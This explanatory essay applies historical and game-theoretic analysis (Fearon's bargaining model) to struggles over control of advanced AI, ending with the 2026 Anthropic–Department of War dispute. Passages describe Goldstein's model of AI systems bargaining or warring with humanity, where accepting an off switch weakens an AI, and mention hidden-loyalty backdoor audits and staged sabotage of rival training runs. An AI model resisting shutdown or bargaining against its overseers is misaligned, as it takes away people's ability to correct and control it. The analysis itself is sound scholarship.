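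A printing workshop could produce hundreds of copies of a pamphlet in the time a scribe needed for a few. Printers could find the paper, skilled workers and customers they needed in many towns, and if a ruler banned a book, they could often move to another ruler's territory. This helped critics of the Catholic Church, including Martin Luther, reach a large public before the authorities could stop them. The economist Jared Rubin found that towns with a press by 1500 were considerably more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The Reformation spread power more widely, but more than a century of religious wars followed.

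Rulers tried to regain control by limiting who could print. In 1557 the English Crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, a near-monopoly on printing, and the guild helped the government find illegal books. That system lasted, with interruptions, until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. Governments also printed their own laws, forms and propaganda, so the press strengthened both states and their critics.

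Open-weight models are the closest modern equivalent to the printing press. But a merchant in a medium-sized town could afford a good press, while only a few companies can pay to develop a frontier model. The press would have dispersed much less power if three workshops had owned all the best presses and rented them out by the hour. A press also didn't change the meaning of what its owner chose to print, whereas every copy of a model could carry the same hidden bias.

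### Which parallels hold for AI

The strongest parallel is the theory that those in power have to satisfy the people they need. It roughly fits two opposite cases, mass armies and oil states. Governments that needed millions of soldiers taxed the rich more heavily, and autocrats who could live on oil money were less likely to give way to democracy. Everyone who held concentrated power in these cases still depended on many other people, some of whom AI could replace more easily than others.

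| Who held power | People they still needed | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Indian soldiers, bankers and tax officials | It could do most of the accounting and tax work, but replacing soldiers would take capable robots |
| Railways and Standard Oil | Train crews, oil producers and shippers | It could run the trains, but the companies would still need oil and customers |
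| Governments with mass armies | Conscripts and weapons workers | It could replace both if autonomous weapons and factories worked well |
| Oil states | Oil workers, security forces and foreign buyers | It could replace the first two groups, but not the buyers |
| Farmers with threshing machines | Soldiers and a few farm workers | It could do the farm work, but the farmers would still need someone to protect their property |

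If an entry in the last column depends on robots, the old checks may survive for years after AI takes over office work. Even if the East India Company had automated its 250 clerks, it could still have lost India to a mutiny. Outside buyers and suppliers would be the hardest to replace, since an AI system cannot supply oil or minerals that another country owns.

The comparison between AI companies and the East India Company is weaker than it first appears. Bogart cites a count of 28 companies chartered for foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most of them with a monopoly over some region. Only the East India Company went on to rule India, so judging by those companies alone, the chance that a privileged trading firm would acquire such an empire was about 4 per cent. The Levant Company traded in the eastern Mediterranean for more than two centuries without conquering anyone, but essays about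 AI rarely mention it. The East India Company conquered Bengal during the collapse of the Mughal Empire, an opportunity that AI companies may never have.

The other cases are famous for similar reasons. People remember technologies that led to riots, empires or religious wars, and pay less attention to the typewriter or the refrigerator. Andersen and Ross found the same mistake in the analysis of 53 resource-rich countries, which had no comparison group. A fair test would start with a list of important technologies, chosen without regard to what happened next, and then count how often power became more concentrated. Deciding which technologies most resemble AI would still be hard.

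Historical patterns can also change within a few years. Oil had no clear effect on the spread of democracy until the profits moved from companies to governments, and a researcher in 1965 could reasonably have concluded that it never would. Evidence from threshing machines or conscription may be just as unreliable for predicting what happens in an economy where AI does most of the work. It is more useful for the near future, while AI is changing which people the powerful need but they still need many people.

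Monopolies on a new technology have often been short. Gutenberg and Fust had competitors in printing within about a decade, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Monopolies that also had legal privileges or control of transport lasted longer. The East India Company ruled Indian territory for about a century after the Battle of Plassey, and Standard Oil lasted 41 years before its break-up. In both cases, opponents had time to form alliances, start rival businesses and change the law. If an AI company or a government could make its position permanent within a few years, its opponents might not have time to do any of these things.

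## Why a dispute over control can end in conflict

People who think they are running out of time to stop a rival have a reason to fight early, but fighting causes losses on both sides. The political scientist James Fearon treated these losses as the central puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he reasoned that a war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they agreed in advance to roughly the division it would produce, they could keep what it would have destroyed. The same reasoning applies to a coup, the sabotage of an AI project or the seizure of a data centre.

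### Why a settlement should exist

Suppose a government and an AI company both want control of a very capable AI system, and control is worth 100. If they fight, the government wins everything with probability 0.7, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. The government expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and the company expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Fighting therefore leaves them 80 in total, while a peaceful split leaves 100, so both sides do better with any split that gives the government between 60 and 80, such as 65 to 35.

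The range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, which Fearon calls the bargaining range, is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, in this case 20. AI could narrow it. If robots and automated hacking halved those losses, both sides would prefer a deal only if it gave the government between 65 and 75.

Fearon assumes that each side acts as one and doesn't enjoy gambling with its survival. Real leaders may be reckless, or may expect to keep the gains while other people bear the losses. Fearon accepts that such leaders cause wars, but he asks whether sensible leaders could still end up fighting. He gives three reasons they might: private information, stakes that can't be divided, and commitment problems.

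### Secrets and bluffs

Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose the company has a secret model that raises its chance of winning to 0.6, while the government still puts its own chance at 0.7. The company expects 50 from fighting and the government expects 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

The company could tell the government about the model, but the government would have little reason to believe it, because a company without such a model would also want to seem strong. Proving the claim may also be self-defeating, since a company that showed it could shut down the army's communications would reveal which flaw the army needed to repair. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's forces were better than most Russians thought, but Japan would have made victory less likely by explaining how it planned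 to win.

Secrets are a less convincing explanation for long wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's strength. Learning more can even make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain gave way to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war once it was fairly confident that it could never satisfy him.

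### A prize that nobody can divide

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. Control of an AI system might seem so too if the system can obey only one person. Fearon considers this explanation for war logically possible but rarely convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts without a war.

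Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for conflict. The government and the company could hold a lottery that gave the government a 70 per cent chance of control. Their expected gains would be 70 and 30, compared with 60 and 20 from fighting. But the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, because if the government lost the draw, it would still have its police and soldiers and could fight.

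### A deal that the company cannot keep

Commitment problems are most dangerous when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose that 10 of the 100 arrives this year and 90 later, and that the company is growing so fast that the government's chance of winning will fall to 0.4 next year. The government can fight now or wait.

- **Fighting now** still gives the government 60.
- **Waiting** gives it at most the whole 10 this year. Next year, with 90 left, it could expect 0.4 × 90 − 10 = 26 from fighting, and the company could expect 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44. The company would accept nothing below 44, so the government would end up with between 26 and 46 of the 90, depending on who bargained better. Its total from waiting is between 36 and 56.

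The government attacks because even the best result of waiting would give it less than 60. A permanent split of 65 for the government and 35 for the company would have been better for both. But if the government took the first 10, the company would owe it another 55 next year and keep only 35, although it could get 44 by fighting. The company would therefore break the agreement, and the government can foresee this.

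Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even when both sides understand the situation and the company isn't planning an attack.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Call what a side can secure by fighting its fallback. If we ignore any preference for money now over money later, a fight follows when

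rise in the growing side's fallback > total value − both sides' present fallbacks.

The company's fallback rises by 24, from 20 to 44. The right-hand side, the amount peace would save, is 100 − (60 + 20) = 20. Since 24 is more than 20, no peaceful offer that the company could be trusted to honour is good enough. A slower or smaller shift might not have this effect.

The thing under dispute can also be a source of power. If a company gets more chips in return for cooperating, they will strengthen its position in the next negotiation. According to Fearon, Finland refused Stalin's demand for some small islands in 1939 largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell shows that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. In one version of his model, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession would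 have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. A few thousand chips probably wouldn't raise it that much, but handing over a model that could automate AI research might.

### Companies, factions and rival states

A company and its government can normally make promises binding by signing a contract that the courts will enforce. The worked example therefore applies to a company that might one day ignore the courts, perhaps because the state could no longer function without its systems. The government has a commitment problem too, because it can promise never to nationalise the company and then change the law. A company that expects this may hide its progress or move copies of its model abroad, and either step would alarm the government.

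Political parties usually accept losing an election because they expect a fair chance at the next one. If the governing party controlled an army of robots that obeyed only the president, its promise to hold that election would be much less credible. The opposition might try to act before then, while human soldiers could still take its side.

Rivalry between factions can also push a country into a foreign war. Powell argues that a faction may prefer a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80 per cent of a country's gains if it stays in power and 20 per cent if it loses power. It has an even chance of staying if it makes peace with a foreign rival, and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. Its expected share is 50 per cent after peace and 74 per cent after victory. If the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 and war destroys 20 of it, fighting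 is worth 56 to the country. The rival would give up as much as 76 to avoid war. But the faction would get only 38 from that settlement and about 41 from war. AI could strengthen this temptation if a wartime emergency gave the leader an excuse to automate the army and the police.

Rival states have no court above them that can enforce a deal. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but Fearon himself thinks the fear of decline mostly makes leaders more willing to run risks that arise for other reasons. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory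 to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

### How fear starts a scramble

A dispute can turn violent even when nobody's strength is changing, if striking first gives a big advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust a truce.

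Suppose the government would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first but only 0.4 if the company did. The government can then expect 60 from striking first, and the company can expect 50 from doing so. Since these add up to more than 100, any split gives at least one side less than it could expect from striking first. AI could create this first-strike advantage if a surprise cyberattack could disable the other side's systems before they responded.

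Fear can be enough to start a conflict among several factions, even when none of them wants to rule. Imagine six groups of generals, ministers and company heads. Each values normal politics at 100, a risky attempt to seize power at 60, and rule by somebody else at 0. A group should stay out as long as it thinks the chance of somebody else seizing power is below 40 per cent. A single rival with a 10 per cent chance is well below that threshold, but with five such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Every group then has a reason to move first, although all six would prefer that nobody did.

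This is the "scramble for power" in the 80,000 Hours profile. It could begin with ordinary precautions. A minister might put loyal staff in charge of the army's AI systems to stop a general from doing the same, and the general would struggle to tell this from preparation for a coup. Fearon thinks two states that both prefer peace to a surprise attack should be able to reassure each other by talking. Six factions would find that harder, since a real plotter would offer the same reassurances.

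He also doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. AI may be more dangerous in this respect because its abilities change so quickly that rivals may have no such experience to reassure them.

Racing to build the best AI can be a slower form of the same scramble. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, compare two ways of ranking a state's options:

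| Outcome for one state | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' ranking, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. On the other ranking, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, because a hurried project may lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone. But it should still race if it expects its rival to, so a race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The numbers show only an order of preference. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a full race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries.

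### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states threaten sabotage to keep any one of them from dominating the others through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, which discourages nuclear war. A state that tried to build an AI far better than people at nearly everything would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

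The rivals could respond in stages. They would start with spying, then secretly damage training runs, for example by bribing insiders or corrupting data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by putting it underground, because the data centres would take three to five times as long to build and saboteurs could strike during construction.

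In the bargaining model, a successful threat prevents the shift in power that would make a preventive war attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default but must be maintained. They recommend that states agree on what each stage of retaliation means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report whether it was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

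*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence of this kind needs red lines that other states can monitor. The state making the threat must also be able and willing to carry it out. Security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but poor enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could buy time but would probably not last. Better algorithms and chips will reduce the need for huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. If AI also makes projects much harder to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was finishing a secret system might then bomb a data centre and start a nuclear war.

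MAIM also works only if all the important governments believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not understand why a rival is threatening to attack a research project. The forbidden act could also be harder to notice than a nuclear attack, since it might be only a few weeks of unusually good research. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater. Sabotage seems more useful for delaying one large, visible project than for keeping the peace permanently.

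### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end, and some people wanted to use it while it lasted. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union (Hendrycks et al.), but the American government did not attack.

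A commitment problem helped defeat the main attempt at a settlement. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was itself most exposed.

Preventive war was still unattractive for several reasons. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so the matter seemed less urgent than it was. Many Americans would have regarded an unprovoked attack as a crime. The worked example shows how much the harm from fighting matters. The government is certain to attack only if the harm to each side is less than 12. If the harm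 is 20 each, the government would expect 50 from fighting and could get as much as 66 by waiting.

A state may also attack because guarding against an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Powell illustrates this with a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A country that had to spend a large part of its income every year to keep up in AI might reason in the same way.

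The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a large expected shift in power does not make war inevitable. It is weaker evidence that states will refrain from limited attacks. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Secretly damaging a training run would be far less destructive than a nuclear war and might kill nobody, so leaders who would never start a war might still approve it. The other side might then retaliate, and the two might fail to agree on where to stop.

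### Could people and AI systems go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

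He expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war, because multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to performance in one and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People might also be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. Power could shift quickly, since AI systems may improve suddenly or learn to improve themselves. Some obvious compromises would also shift power. For example, if an AI agreed to let people install an off switch, it would be much weaker in every later negotiation.

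Once a war began, it might be unusually hard to limit. Human enemies often settle on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, without negotiating. These limits work partly because each side has similar things to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

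Goldstein recommends better tests of what AI can do and limits on how fast it improves. He also suggests giving AI systems property rights, a vote or even a territory such as Antarctica, so that they would have something to lose. But property and territory are sources of power, so granting them could cause the shift in power that makes a preventive war attractive. Measuring and slowing AI progress would reduce the danger without that side effect, and would also help if the conflict were between groups of people instead.

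### How smaller wars could make matters worse

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts deserve more attention. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

The direct route to a great-power war can be broken into four parts: how often smaller wars happen, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to relieve that pressure. AI could worsen the last two by shortening the time for decisions and filling the news with convincing fakes. In the bargaining model, the shorter time and the fakes would both make it harder for each side to learn what the other can and will do. Smaller wars also let countries test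 AI weapons, which could speed up an arms race. Such tests might also help, because rivals who have seen a weapon fail are less likely to overestimate it.

The historical evidence is mixed. None of the Cold War's proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked. They have stronger evidence that fighting skills spread. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. So far, however, human skill with drones has spread from war zones, but knowledge of AI has not.

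They conclude that smaller wars probably raise the risks of great-power war and catastrophic terrorism. They are much less sure that an army under pressure would deploy an AI it could not control. They estimate the direction of each effect but not its size, so the study is a reason to investigate these wars but does not show that they are nearly as dangerous as a clash between nuclear powers.

### What would make a settlement easier to keep

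Small changes to the worked example can remove the government's reason to attack. The last column shows the most the government could hope for, because it assumes that the company accepts the least it could have got by fighting.

| Change to the example | Government's gain from fighting now | Its best possible gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 56 |
| A limit on chips keeps its chance of winning next year at 0.5 | 60 | 65 |
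| Its chance falls to 0.4 over three years, with the value arriving at 10 a year | 60 | 68 |

In the last two rows a peaceful deal is possible but not guaranteed, because the company might bargain harder. The second row illustrates Fearon's point that a rising power can gain by giving up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. In the same way, a company could protect itself by accepting a limit on its chips. The third row shows why gradual progress is safer than a sudden jump, even when both lead to the same place.

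Verification helps with secrecy because an inspector can confirm how many chips a company has when others don't trust its word. It helps ensure that parties keep an agreement only if violations, once discovered, lead to penalties severe enough to deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard economic sanctions as a starting point, but they say there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a state that expects to dominate the world. Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly, since an annual inspection would be of little use if the balance of power could change in three months.

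Shared ownership could give the weaker side a lasting claim on the gains. If the government in the example held 65 per cent of the company's shares, it would have less reason to fear the company's growth. But shares are only a legal promise, and a company strong enough to defy the courts could stop paying dividends. The claim would be safer if the government also physically controlled something the company needed, such as its power supply or half of its data centres.

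*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up sharply. In the example, the company has most reason to accept a binding limit this year, while the government could still defeat it. By next year, the company would be more likely to win than the government and would have much less to gain from agreeing. The paper also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies.

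## Conflicts over the control of AI since 2025

People in the United States are already fighting over who controls AI, mostly in court and at council meetings. The clearest case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). They agreed that the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, for almost everything, but disagreed about two exceptions.

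### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the defence department to use it for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the court, the two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

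The prohibitions caused no trouble at first. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new military AI platform, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

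Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Amodei considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and purchases, and AI could combine them into a file on every person. As Claude became more reliable, the objection to autonomous weapons would weaken and the one to surveillance would grow stronger.

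### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential rather than too dangerous to use.

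Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had already offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this order threatened Anthropic's backers as well as its sales. Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the military, so they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

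Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that it had become hostile in the press, and that it had demanded a role in approving military operations. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in Anthropic's court filings identified this operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

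The evidence for two of these complaints was weak. An Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, but nobody had tried to stop the operation. Amodei had since told the department that he had no objection to Claude's part in it. The complaint about an "approval role" came from a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The court described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but Michael treated it as a demand to approve military operations.

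On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech, and that they had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

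The government had weakened its own case. Its lawyers no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, and they conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. Officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it. Lin thought that officials who feared sabotage would not behave this way. She did not require the department to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

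The ruling had little effect on the designation under the other law. On 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and its contractors, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports.

The case over that designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson spoke of "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk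 Label* (2026)). The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson in the minority.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
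| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No, they reacted to a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington opinion, reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model works. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought they were irrelevant under the 2018 law. He gave weight to the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Henderson replied in her dissent that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such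 as foreign sabotage. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a threat to national security (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The judges also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model. Katsas relied partly on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had examined the same incident. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military's installed models cannot change by themselves, and the department tests each new one before using it, so a sudden shutdown by Anthropic during a battle is very unlikely.

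Katsas has a better argument about models that Anthropic has yet to train, because the company could in theory train one to refuse in rare circumstances, and testing might not reveal this. Lamerton and Roger's experiments with hidden loyalties showed how easily auditors can miss a narrow bias when they can only question a finished model. But any other company's models carry the same risk, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems. The department's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

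Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the majority's reading as alarmingly broad. It suggests that under this reading, a logistics firm might become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, as might a cloud company by threatening to cut off a government that doesn't pay its bills.

The two judges also disagreed about whether the department had time to hear Anthropic's side first. The majority in Washington accepted that the matter was urgent because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the written determination on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it.

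On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

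Full courts rarely agree to requests for a rehearing. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely in this case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request when Morse wrote on 20 November.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. The boundary between excluded and protected work is unclear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that, as of October, the department had not published the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

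### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, whereas Amodei is unelected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier making itself essential to military operations and then keeping control over which lawful operations it will support. Even a rule that sounds clear can be hard to apply in combat. If software identifies an incoming drone and a soldier has two seconds to object, it's debatable whether the weapon is autonomous, and a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide.

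A private veto over a country's army is itself a dangerous concentration of power, whoever holds it. Many people who admire Anthropic's two prohibitions would object if the head of another AI company refused to let its model help defend an ally he disliked.

Anthropic's best argument starts from its right not to sell. It did not try to stop the department from building autonomous weapons with someone else's model. It also knows more than its customers about where Claude fails, as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing will break. Limiting the department to "lawful" uses may also offer little protection, because the law on surveillance is old and, in practice, the department's own lawyers often decide what it permits. If AI replaces soldiers and analysts who could have refused an order, suppliers might be among the few left who can refuse.

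The government is right that the army should not need a company's permission to fight, but this doesn't justify punishing Anthropic. The department was free to let the contract end and buy another model, as Lin agreed. Many people with no stake in Anthropic's success supported it in court, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

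Anthropic's refusal did little to protect the public from the two uses it feared. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo. If he was right, the Pentagon moved to a supplier with weaker limits. A law against the two uses would bind every supplier and every future Secretary of War, not only the parties to one contract.

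### Why a deal that was "very close" fell through

In the bargaining model, two sides fight despite the losses because they hide information from each other, cannot divide what they are fighting over, or cannot trust each other to keep promises. The disputed issue here was easy to divide, since the sides had agreed on nearly all uses of Claude and were exchanging drafts about the rest.

A bigger obstacle was that neither side could verify the other's promises. Government lawyers argued in court that, whatever a contract allowed, Anthropic could still secretly train its own moral views into a future model. If the department believed this, Amodei's signature would not have satisfied it, and Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment just by accepting the terms. Anthropic, for its part, could not see how the military used Claude and would have had to take the department's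 word that it was respecting the two limits.

The department's response to Anthropic could also affect what other suppliers asked for. Suppose that accepting one supplier's limits would do the department 10 units of harm, while a public fight with Anthropic would do 30. If Anthropic were the only supplier, the department should give in. But if three others would then ask for and get the same terms, giving in would do 40 units of harm, and fighting would be better. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while Katsas found that they were only insisting on an essential contract term. On either account, the dispute mattered to the department well beyond one $200 million agreement.

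A rapid shift in power, which causes preventive wars in the model, explains less. Anthropic's bargaining position improved soon afterwards, because it announced Mythos on 7 April and several agencies wanted access. A government that foresaw this would have had a reason to act in February. However, nothing in Lin's account suggests that Hegseth or Trump was thinking about Mythos. In public, they focused on Anthropic's alleged arrogance and its politics, and the model does not include anger.

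Both sides could bear their losses from the dispute. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. The company still went public in November, and its shares rose sharply on the first day. The department gave up a model that its secretary had praised. Neither side risked destruction, so the dispute is weak evidence about what either would do if it expected to lose power permanently.

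### Data centres and their neighbours

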